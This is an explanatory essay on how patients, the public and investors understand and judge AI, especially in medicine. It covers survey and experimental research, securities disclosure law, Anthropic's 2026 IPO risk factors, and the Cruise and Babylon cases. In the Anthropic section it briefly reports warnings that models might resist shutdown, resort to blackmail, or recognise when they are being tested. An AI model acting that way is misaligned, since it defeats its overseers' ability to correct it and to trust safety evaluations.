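Most patients don't claim to know much about AI in medicine. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 people who had come for CT or MRI scans in Birmingham, Alabama, in the summer of 2024. A third said they had no knowledge of AI in medicine and another third said they had minimal knowledge. 3.6 percent claimed a great deal, and nobody claimed to be an expert. At least some knowledge was claimed by 55 percent of patients with household incomes above $120,000, compared with 17 percent of those with incomes under $30,000. These are self-ratings, so the richer patients may know more or may only be more confident.

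People who say they don't understand medical AI would have a reason to prefer doctors if they really did understand how doctors decide. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five experiments with 2,699 people and found that people mostly think they understand doctors' decisions.

In the first study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for signs of cancer. They then tried to write out the steps and rated themselves again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. People had overestimated how well they understood the doctor's method and realized this when they had to explain it. Their ratings for the algorithm fell less because they had claimed to understand it less to begin with.

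Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it extends beyond AI and skin cancer. *The Impact of the "Illusion of Explanatory Depth" on Health-Related Decision Making* reports the same drop after people tried to explain how various medical interventions worked. They also came to see the interventions as less effective.

The illusion biases the comparison between doctors and algorithms against the algorithms. People in the later experiments believed that they understood human decisions better than algorithmic ones, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. If a patient refuses an algorithm because it is a "black box" but accepts the opinion of a dermatologist whose reasoning she couldn't reconstruct either, opacity can't be her only reason. She may still have good reason to prefer the dermatologist, because she can ask the dermatologist to explain the opinion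 and the dermatologist can lose her licence.

Cadario and colleagues then tried to close the gap by explaining the algorithm. Some participants saw a simple diagram before they said how likely they were to use the service. It showed a photograph of a mole, a library of harmless moles, a library of cancerous ones, and a risk category that depended on which library the mole resembled more. Ratings of how well people felt they understood the algorithm rose by about a point and a half. In one experiment, willingness to use it rose from 4.61 to 5.31 out of 7, level with willingness to use the doctor. In another, it rose from 4.66 to 5.49, still below the 6.07 for the doctor.

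A similar explanation also attracted more clicks outside the laboratory. The researchers ran two versions of a Google advertisement for a real skin-cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times in total. One version stated only that the algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous. The other stated that the algorithm compared their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. The first had a click rate of 3.29 percent and the second 6.36 percent, although clicking on an advertisement does not show that someone would trust the app to assess a suspicious mole.

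These people learned something true about the algorithm from the diagram. A thoughtful person could work out from it that a cancer unlike any in the library might get a low rating, which is worth knowing before relying on such an app. But the researchers set out to raise what they called "subjective understanding", which is how well people feel they understand. The diagram had no error rates, so somebody could look at it, rate her understanding at 6 out of 7, and still not know whether "low risk" meant one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

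The diagram also didn't depend on the app being accurate. An app that missed half of all cancers could use the same two libraries and arrows, and would presumably get much the same boost. That boost is enough for a company that wants more users, but a hospital that wants informed patients would have to question them afterwards, for example about what the app might get wrong.

### Getting the answers right

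Most measures of AI knowledge have relied on people's ratings of their own competence, according to Tully, Longoni and Appel in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). They therefore wrote two multiple-choice tests of AI literacy, or what a person actually knows about AI. For one, they started with 47 questions about where AI is used, how it works, good practice and regulation, and cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. For the other, they took an existing list of 17 competencies, had two chatbots each write a question for every competency, and kept the more representative question of each pair.

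In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the American population, the median score on the longer test was 13 out of 25, while undergraduates scored 18. Neither test covers any particular medical system, so a patient with a high score has the background to follow an explanation but may not understand the software used on her ward.

Before running the studies, Tully and colleagues polled four groups, and between 64 and 74 percent of each expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers. The studies mostly found the opposite. People in the American sample said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, including creating a recipe and suggesting what to do on a date. For each additional correct answer, preference for AI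 was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, so a person with 18 correct answers would score one point lower than a person with 8.

Among 401 online workers, those with lower scores also reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months, so the pattern wasn't limited to hypothetical preferences. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and enthusiasm for new technology.

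A comparison of 27 countries found a similar pattern but is weaker evidence. Tully and colleagues compared an index of each country's AI "talent", which the news company Tortoise Media had built from job titles, programming activity and coursework, with a late 2021 Ipsos poll that asked questions such as whether AI products make life easier and have more benefits than drawbacks. Average agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in countries with twice the talent score, or a little under 4 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. But the index mainly counts specialists, so a country with thousands of machine learning engineers could score as AI-literate even if its public knows very little about what they do. The poll also predates ChatGPT.

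People who know less about AI want it more, even though they aren't more optimistic about it. In one experiment with 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI thought it was less capable and feared it more. In a follow-up to another experiment, lower scorers thought using AI was less ethical.

Tully and colleagues argue that AI looks like magic to people who don't know how it works. Suppose an AI predicts whether people will find a joke funny. Someone who knows about training data sees a program matching patterns in old jokes, but someone who doesn't may think the machine has a sense of humour, and her astonishment makes her want to use it. Participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe.

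It is less certain how much of the relationship perceived magic explains. In the American sample, it accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points per correct answer, out of a total of 0.10, so most of the relationship remains unexplained. In the next experiment, which also measured awe, the path through magic and awe was about as large as the whole relationship, but that relationship was much smaller (0.04).

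If the pattern arises because AI seems magical, it should disappear when a task doesn't seem to need human qualities. The last study tested this with 1,006 people and pairs of tasks from ten fields, including health care. Some participants judged tasks that seemed to call for distinctly human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet. Others judged matching tasks that didn't, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. Each correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points in the first group and raised it by 0.08 in the second. People who knew more about AI were more willing to use it for tasks like fact-checking and less willing to use it for tasks like writing editorials, which seems like a reasonable distinction.

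Careless answers could explain some of this. People who click through a survey without reading it will do badly on a quiz, and their stated preferences will tend to land near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly want a human to write editorials and are happy for software to check facts, the careless ones will seem keener than the others on AI for the first task and warier of it for the second, which is the same reversal. The researchers used attention checks, and the student result held when they left out those who had failed, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it.

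Reading a scan or calculating a sepsis score seems closer to fact-checking than to writing an editorial, so for much of medicine one would expect patients who understand AI better to be more willing to accept it. McGhee and colleagues' survey loosely fits this expectation. If there were strong evidence that AI improves care, 82 percent of the high-income patients would want it applied to their scans, compared with 57 percent of the low-income patients, who also claimed less knowledge of AI. However, income doesn't measure understanding of AI, and the two groups may also differ in how well hospitals have treated them. The pattern may reverse for a chatbot that comforts a frightened patient, because comforting people does seem to take a human being. If Tully and colleagues are right, the patients most willing to accept such a chatbot would be those who understand it least.

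Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may do well to target customers with low AI literacy and to promote "an aura of magic" around their products. They add that this does not justify exploiting such people and that products should serve their needs. The advice is still a little uncomfortable when applied to patients. A patient who agrees to something because it seems like magic has agreed without the understanding that consent requires, even if the product meets her needs.

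AI literacy only partly protects people from trusting inaccurate AI advice. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) found that people put too much trust in medical advice written by AI even when it is inaccurate. Someone with a perfect score on both of Tully's tests would know that chatbots sometimes sound confident when they are wrong. But to spot an error in two fluent paragraphs about a drug interaction, she would also need medical knowledge, which people who ask a chatbot may not have.

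### Does informing people make them accept AI?

Tully and colleagues cite researchers who recommend educating people about technology to increase its adoption. The skin-cancer experiments support this idea, while the literacy tests mostly count against it. However, Cadario and colleagues gave people an explanation and measured what changed, whereas Tully and colleagues compared people who already knew different amounts, and acknowledge that they didn't teach anyone anything. People who have learned about AI over several years may differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

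A Norwegian experiment comes closer to testing the claim. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) used a deliberative poll, in which ordinary people study an issue, discuss it, and answer the same questions before and after. It covered three decisions that public authorities might make with the help of AI: where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners to parole. A wrong parole decision can keep someone in prison for years or free someone who goes on to kill, though none of the three decisions is a medical emergency.

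The participants read briefing material and talked it over in small groups. Each group then voted on two questions to put to a panel of experts, and the whole process was repeated with new discussion points. In all, 118 people took part in the deliberation and 89 served as a control group. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale where 1 is very strong opposition, 4 is neutral and 7 is very strong support:

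| Use of AI | Deliberated: before | Deliberated: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Granting parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Among those who deliberated, support for each use rose by close to a point, while it hardly changed in the control group, which is decent evidence that the event made people more favourable. Opinion on parole moved from mild opposition to just above neutral, but parole remained the least popular of the three uses.

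It is harder to say whether knowledge caused this. The participants rated their own knowledge, so the study has the same gap as the skin-cancer experiments. By their own account they hadn't learned a great deal about AI, as their average rating improved by about 0.4 of a step on a five-step scale and ended just short of "somewhat good". They had also spent a day in serious conversation with strangers, and experts had answered questions the participants chose. Being taken seriously could have improved their opinion of the government's plans, and the study's design can't separate that from the effect of the facts.

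The participants weren't quite typical either. The researchers drew 24,001 Norwegians at random and recruited 207. These recruits resembled the rest fairly well in age, sex and income, but 61 percent had a higher education, compared with 37 percent of everyone drawn, and more of them had voted. Unlike a prisoner awaiting a parole hearing, for example, most were presumably also thinking about AI that would decide about somebody else, which may have made them more accepting, as in Longoni's earlier experiments.

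The parole result doesn't fit well with the idea that demystifying AI makes it less attractive. Judging whether a prisoner has changed seems to take human insight, so on Tully and colleagues' account, support should have fallen as people learned what the software does. Instead, it rose about as much as for the other two uses. Perhaps a day isn't long enough to make AI seem less magical, or perhaps these participants didn't see a government database as magical to begin with.

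Similar exercises elsewhere give the Norwegian result some support. Nesta, a British innovation agency, reports from its own deliberative research that people adjust how concerned they are when they learn what managers have done about the risks, though it warns that they will probably also see through spin. It too found support for AI in healthcare and opposition in criminal justice. Meta, which sells AI products, collaborated on a later deliberative poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it remains unclear how much such shifts vary between demographic groups. This matters because the Pew figures suggest that groups have quite different starting points.

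A better test of understanding would tell some people that a system is reliable and others that it often fails. People who understood should become more willing to use the system in the first case and less willing in the second. The German experiment on hospital AI came close to this, because some people read that the system made more mistakes than doctors, and they supported it less. They could use this comparison without knowing how the software worked, and the mole diagram did not include one.

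## How far apart are investors and the public?

In April 2026, investors and the American public came close to agreeing on whether AI will be a net positive or a net negative for society within five years. Just Capital, an American non-profit that polls people about how companies should behave, has asked both groups this question since the autumn of 2025. Its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers the April round, which was the third. One might expect investors to think much better of AI than the public does, because the people who pay for AI systems to be developed are rarely the ones those systems make decisions about.

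| Expect a net positive | Investors | Public | Corporate leaders | Investors minus public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80% | 58% | 93% | 22 points (±8) |
| January 2026 | 94% | 66% | 90% | 28 points (±6) |
| April 2026 | 76% | 70% | 90% | 6 points (±9) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent margins of error for the gap, which follow from the published percentages and sample sizes. Call the investors' share p₁ and their number n₁, and the public's p₂ and n₂. If both groups were simple random samples, the margin would be:

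1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 101 investors and 1,000 members of the public in April, the margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 101 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000), or 8.8 points. The result is compatible with investors being anywhere from 3 points less optimistic than the public to 15 points more optimistic, so there may have been no gap. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of investors. Polling another 10,000 members of the public would only reduce the margin to 8.4 points.

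The gap closed mainly because investors became less optimistic. Their share fell by 18 points between January and April, with a margin of error of about 10, while the public's rise of 4 points was no larger than its margin of error. Just Capital suggests that investors' enthusiasm was at a peak in January, after AI-linked companies had done well on the stock market, and that safety failures and cost overruns had become more apparent by April. This explanation is plausible, but Just Capital offered it after seeing the results.

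Corporate leaders, who decide whether their organisations use AI, were still 20 points more optimistic than the public in April, a gap well outside its margin of error of about 6 points.

### Who answered

The earlier rise among investors, from 80 to 94 percent, may have come mostly from a change in how they were recruited, rather than a change of opinion. Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) drew its 98 investors and analysts from people registered for one event, the Robin Hood Investors Conference. In January and April, Just Capital recruited investment professionals through NewtonX, a market research company. About half were portfolio managers or directors, and the rest were analysts or had related jobs. Because the January and April samples came from the same supplier, the fall between them is better evidence of a change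 of opinion than the earlier rise. Neither was a random sample of investors, though, so the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

The public sample changed as well. In the autumn, the Harris Poll questioned 2,052 adults without screening them. From January, it surveyed only people who used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it, which excluded about 28 percent of adults in January and 20 percent in April. Still, 34 percent of the January respondents described themselves as sceptical about AI and its daily uses. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) warns readers to treat changes since the first round as signs of direction, not precise trends.

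The screening could account for the public's entire rise from 58 to 66 percent. If 37 percent of the people excluded in January would have called AI a net positive, the figure for all adults would still have been 58 percent. If the same share of the fifth of adults excluded in April would have said so, the figure for the whole public would be about 63 percent, and the gap with investors would be around 13 points instead of 6.

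The 37 percent is an assumption. But people with no interest in AI, whom hospitals also treat, are probably less keen on it than average, so investors and the public as a whole were probably further apart in April than the published figures suggest.

### Seventy percent or sixteen

Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, between Just Capital's second and third rounds, and got a very different result. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16 percent of 5,119 American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 11 percent thought AI was currently having a positive effect, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*.

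| Poll | Who could answer | Time span | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Capital, autumn 2025 | All adults | Within 5 years | 58% | 42% | None reported |
| Just Capital, January 2026 | AI users and people interested in AI | Within 5 years | 66% | 34% | None reported |
| Pew, February 2026 | All adults | Next 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | All adults | Now | 11% | 39% | 50% |

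In the three polls open to all adults, the negative share stays at about 40 percent, while the positive share ranges from 11 to 58 percent. People who think AI is bad for society seem to say so however the pollster asks. The positive share probably depends much more on how pollsters count people with mixed feelings.

Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative", which 31 percent did, and another 13 percent chose "not sure". Just Capital's positive and negative shares add up to 100 percent, with no middle answer. If these two Pew groups, 44 percent in total, had been forced to choose and had all picked positive, Pew's positive share would have been 60 percent, close to Just Capital's 58. They probably would not all have made the same choice, so Just Capital's lack of a middle option is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

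Another likely reason is that the two surveys ask about different time spans. Someone who expects AI to make work easier by 2031 but ruin the job market by 2046 could honestly give Just Capital a positive answer and Pew a negative one.

Screening also makes the samples differ. In April, 72 percent of Just Capital's public respondents used AI for personal purposes, whereas 49 percent of Pew's used chatbots, although "AI" is a broader term. But even respondents familiar with AI weren't very optimistic on Pew's question. Among those who had heard or read a lot about AI, 20 percent expected a positive effect and 39 percent a negative one. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66 percent, yet only 14 percent of them expected a positive effect and 48 percent a negative one. The polls differ in wording, time span and sample, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes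 to the gap between their results.

Pew's results don't separate out investors. The nearest comparison is by income, since professional investors are presumably well paid. Twenty-three percent of upper-income adults expected a positive effect on society, compared with 14 percent of lower-income adults. Income is a poor stand-in for being an investor, but both figures are far below 76 percent.

Investors might also look less enthusiastic if they could choose a middle answer. In April, 82 percent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on unemployment and 76 percent expected it to be a net positive for society, so at least 58 percent expected both. More investors than members of the public expected harm to jobs (82 percent versus about 58 percent) and to the environment (57 percent versus 35 percent).

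Investors see the harms of AI but are optimistic because they seem to think the benefits outweigh them. Ninety-six percent expected AI to be good for innovation, compared with 70 percent of the public. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms may depend on who gets the benefits and who suffers the harms. Among the public, 72 percent thought companies' use of AI benefits shareholders, and only 32 percent thought it benefits workers.

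### Worry about safety

Just Capital also asks how concerned people are about "safety and security", which it describes as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI. It reports the share who choose 8, 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Among investors, that share was 62 percent in the autumn, 50 percent in January and 62 percent in April. Among the public, it fell from 53 percent in the autumn to 47 percent in January. The two groups were therefore almost equally concerned about safety in January, when they were furthest apart on whether AI would be good for society.

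Just Capital attributes the investors' renewed worry to events between January and April. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Autonomous agents called OpenClaw became popular, and there were documented cases of leaked data and a wiped database. A widely read memo for investors described how AI might damage the economy.

These events may well have alarmed people who follow technology shares. But with about 100 investors in each round, a 12-point change has a margin of error of about 14 points, so both the fall and the recovery could be due to chance. Worry about "social stability", meaning jobs, wages and inequality, fell from 58 to 38 percent and then rose to 55. Those changes are less likely to be due to chance, because both are larger than their margins of error.

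In a fourth round in July, with 128 investors, all three groups were again more concerned about safety and security than about American competitiveness, according to Just Capital's *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026).

Investors are closer to the public than to corporate leaders on how much companies should spend on safety. In April, 56 percent of investors and 59 percent of the public thought companies should spend more than 5 percent of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety. Most corporate leaders (54 percent) thought up to 5 percent was appropriate.

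In January, investors were more likely than the public to want AI to face more regulatory oversight than social media had (79 percent against 59 percent). But in the autumn, the public had supported government action across a broader range of policies, while investors concentrated on a few, such as misinformation and the labelling of AI-generated content. Investors might also want clear rules for different reasons than patients do, for instance because such rules make it easier to predict which products can be sold.

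Members of the public can also be optimistic about AI and still want caution. In an August poll of 1,000 adults, Just Capital found that the heaviest users of AI most strongly supported slowing its development. A patient who uses a chatbot every day may therefore still want a hospital to adopt AI slowly.

### Optimism about what?

Just Capital's surveys measure expectations and concerns about AI, and they report no test of how well investors or anyone else understands it. Its January report nevertheless describes investors and corporate leaders as "the more informed audiences" when it discusses jobs. At the time, 10 percent of investors thought large-scale job losses were the most likely outcome over the next two or three years, compared with 30 percent of the public. By April, the investors' figure had doubled to 20 percent, while the public's had not changed.

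Investors may know more than the public about which companies are buying AI and what it costs, but that doesn't mean they know how to read a medical system's error rates. Giving investors Tully and colleagues' AI literacy tests would be a better first step toward finding out what they understand than asking how optimistic they are.

The surveys also don't cover life-and-death decisions. Just Capital asks whether companies' use of AI will have good or bad effects on 11 things, including productivity, consumer prices, privacy and investor returns, but not health. In January, it added "inaccurate outputs" and "erosion of human oversight" to its list of safety threats. These two come closest to medical risks such as a missed case of sepsis or a doctor who approves whatever the software recommends. All three groups were more worried about misinformation and malicious use, which is a reasonable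 ranking for AI in general but is weak evidence of what they would fear most in a hospital.

When asked about "AI", most people think of something other than life-and-death decisions. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent mentioned chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, 1 percent medicine or health care, and fewer than half a percent driverless cars. A person who expects AI to be good for society may be thinking of help with emails, and would not necessarily accept software that decides who gets an intensive care bed.

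For people with retirement savings, the answer may also depend on whether they are thinking as investors or as patients. Just Capital's monthly National AI Monitor asks Americans separately about AI's effect on them as workers, customers and shareholders, among other roles. As an investor, one 34-year-old man with a lower income felt very positive about AI. "My 401k [retirement account] is doing pretty well and AI is driving the market," he wrote.

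## What do investors learn about safety before they fund a system?

An investor who knows exactly how often a medical system fails can be right to fund it even when the patients it would treat should refuse it.

### An investor's bet

Suppose a start-up is building software that starts sepsis treatment without waiting for a clinician, and an investor invests $10 million. There is a 10 percent chance that hospitals buy the software and her shares become worth $300 million. Otherwise, her shares become worthless. Her expected return is 10 percent of $300 million, or $30 million, $20 million more than she put in.

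She will probably lose this bet, so she makes others. With 20 independent bets like it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, and a single success more than covers the $200 million she has invested.

Suppose the software misses 4 of every 20 deteriorating patients, while nurses on an ordinary ward miss 2. Hospitals might still buy it because it lets them employ fewer nurses. A patient who knew these figures should ask for the nurses. The investor may have studied the same figures in more detail, but they affect her return only if they change how many hospitals buy the software or what the company later has to pay. She can lose at most $10 million, and the patients suffer any injuries.

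The company may have to compensate the people it injures. Let H be the harm to patients if the software succeeds, in millions of dollars, and s the share of it that the company ends up paying. If each dollar of compensation takes a dollar off the value of her shares, then in millions:

expected profit = 0.10 × max(0, 300 − s × H) − 10

The formula uses "max" because shareholders owe nothing more once the company runs out of money. If the company pays for all the harm, her expected profit disappears when H reaches $200 million. If it pays for a quarter, harm to patients could reach $800 million before she had a financial reason to stay out. If it pays for none, her expected profit doesn't depend on H.

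Liability raises s, but only when patients sue and win. To win, a patient has to find out that software was involved and then show that it caused the injury. Nearly half of American adults in Pew's survey couldn't say whether it was involved in their own care. Regulators can be a bigger threat to the investor, since withdrawing permission to sell a product can wipe out $300 million overnight. Reputation also matters, because hospitals talk to each other. And a product that doesn't work may lose customers, as when UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton.

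All four pressures are stronger when people can see the harm and trace it to the product. A car that hits a pedestrian leaves a victim, witnesses and video. When software fails to flag a deteriorating patient, the harm is harder to trace to the software because sick patients sometimes get worse anyway.

### What counts as material

Under American securities law, a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). For an uncertain event, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh both how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company. In consent law, many courts instead consider what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding about treatment.

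A fact can be important to patients but not to investors, or the reverse. Imagine a company with $2 billion in annual revenue whose sepsis software misses half of all cases in dialysis patients. Dialysis patients make up 1 percent of the patients it monitors, and the company expects to pay $5 million in compensation, or 0.25 percent of revenue. An investor could reasonably consider that a minor cost, even though the missed cases are a serious risk to dialysis patients. If a hospital chain that provides 30 percent of the company's revenue were about to switch to a cheaper supplier, every investor would want to know, but a patient would learn nothing about her treatment from it.

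Sometimes investors and patients need the same fact. Matrixx Initiatives, which made the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. When shareholders sued, the company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material to investors. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2011. But Zicam brought in about 70 percent of Matrixx's sales. If a conglomerate had earned only 1 percent of its sales from the same spray, its investors would have faced much less risk, even though the spray would have been just as dangerous to users.

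A company doesn't have to publish every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. A company that sells shares to the public must list its main risks in a prospectus. A start-up that raises money privately from a few venture capital funds usually has no such duty, so what its investors learn depends on what they ask and what the founders choose to show them.

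### What AI developers told investors in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, applied to sell shares to the public on October 26. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors. The risk section in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is 38 pages long, although SpaceX owns an AI developer, xAI, and launches rockets.

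Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. It regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In an earlier draft of the filing, the company admitted that models may recognise when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

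That last admission would interest a patient as well, since a hospital that relies on a developer's safety tests has the same problem. But Anthropic mostly describes harm to people as something that could harm the company. It says that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which "could adversely affect our business". SpaceX took the same approach to the sexualised images of women and children that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced. Reuters reported in *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) that the company had warned of lawsuits, liability and "loss of access to certain markets".

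Companies disclose risk factors to inform investors and to help protect themselves if those investors later sue. A long list may therefore reflect careful lawyers as much as a dangerous product. The warnings that journalists have quoted describe what could happen, such as safeguards failing, but don't give any probabilities.

Investors also couldn't learn from the draft how much Anthropic was spending on safety research. Earlier in September, the company had said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. Most of the investors in Just Capital's April poll wanted companies to spend more than 5 percent of their AI investment on safety, but they can't tell from one week's share of research computing whether Anthropic meets that standard.

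Insurance would normally give investors an outside opinion of the risk, because an insurer has to price it. Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the earlier formula, s would be smallest for the worst harms, because the company could not pay for them and perhaps nobody else could.

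Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors must therefore consider people the technology might injure, but those people get no vote and no right to refuse. The filing's cover carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so regulators can demand a disclosure without checking that a model is as safe as its developer believes.

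The warnings didn't deter many buyers. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the close, investors who had bought at the offering price were up 17 percent, and those who had bought at the open were down 13 percent.

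These investors may have read the safety warnings and judged the risks to be small, or they may have known about them for years. A bleaker possibility is that the share price may hardly reflect the worst harm in the prospectus. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Every other investment would too, so an investor who thinks only about returns has no reason to pay less for the shares because of that outcome.

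### Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, shows what can happen when harm is visible. In October 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her underneath the car for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

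More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's motor vehicle regulator the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff planned to show officials the full video without describing what it showed. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise gave journalists an account that emphasised the human driver and left out what its own car did after stopping. Shareholders who relied on the news would have believed that the car had braked and not moved again.

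The regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, the company agreed to pay the federal road safety agency $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 in a criminal case, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

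The woman survived with serious injuries. Press reports put her settlement at between $8 million and $12 million, several times the two federal penalties combined. These sums were small next to the $10 billion GM lost because Cruise lost its permits and the trust of regulators, and because GM decided that a robotaxi business would take too much time and money to build. The pressures on investors worked in the end, but they did not protect the woman, who had never agreed to share the road with the car. Cruise lost its permits three weeks after she was injured.

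### Babylon

In June 2018, Babylon Health, a British company that offered video appointments and a symptom-checking chatbot, claimed that its AI had scored 81 percent on questions representative of the exam that British family doctors take, against an average pass mark of 72 percent. *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, by Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong (2018), found no convincing evidence in the company's work that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and concluded that it might do significantly worse.

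That December, Forbes reported that doctors inside the company had also raised concerns about the chatbot's safety. David Watkins, a cancer specialist who tested the chatbot and posted the results online, found that it could suggest a panic attack as the cause of a woman's heart attack symptoms. Babylon replied in 2020 that he had run about 2,400 tests and found only 20 genuine errors. That is 0.8 percent of the tests, but it isn't an error rate for patients, because Watkins chose which cases to try. In December 2020, the British medicines and devices regulator wrote to him that his concerns were valid and it shared them.

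Much of this criticism was public by June 2021, when Babylon agreed to list in New York through a merger that valued it at $4.2 billion, so investors could have read it before they bought shares. They were investing in a plan to use technology to provide cheaper care, mainly in the United States, where Babylon took fixed payments to look after large groups of patients.

The plan failed because caring for those patients cost more than the payments brought in. By August 2023, the shares were almost worthless, the American business had closed, and administrators were selling the British one. Its patients depended on a new owner to keep their doctors' surgery running. Nobody has publicly established how many people the chatbot wrongly reassured, or whether any of them died.

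Babylon's investors lost nearly everything, but the chatbot's missed diagnoses contributed little to their losses. If the American contracts had been profitable, those investors might have made a lot of money from the symptom checker, even though a careful patient with chest pain should have ignored it.

### AI washing

American authorities punish companies that lie to investors about AI, which is called AI washing. Companies have a motive to exaggerate because they compete to look technologically advanced (Velikodny, *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, 2026). The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges (Reuters, *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims*, 2024).

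Delphia made its claims in regulatory filings, a press release and on its website, as ITPro reported in *Companies face hefty penalties for product hype as the SEC toughens up*. It claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". According to Nexairi, Delphia had collected clients' data but never fed it into an AI system. Intelligize's *SEC Dings Investment Advisors for AI Washing; Are Public Companies Next?* reports the Global Predictions claims, and AI Business' *SEC Fines Advisors $400K for False Statements Regarding AI Use* gives the individual penalties.

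| Company | Claim that authorities called false | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (March 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts" | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital (October 2024) | Its AI traded automatically for clients | $310,000 in penalties for the chief executive and a board member, and repayment of gains |
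| Presto Automation (January 2025) | Its AI took drive-through restaurant orders without human help | Settlement with no fine |
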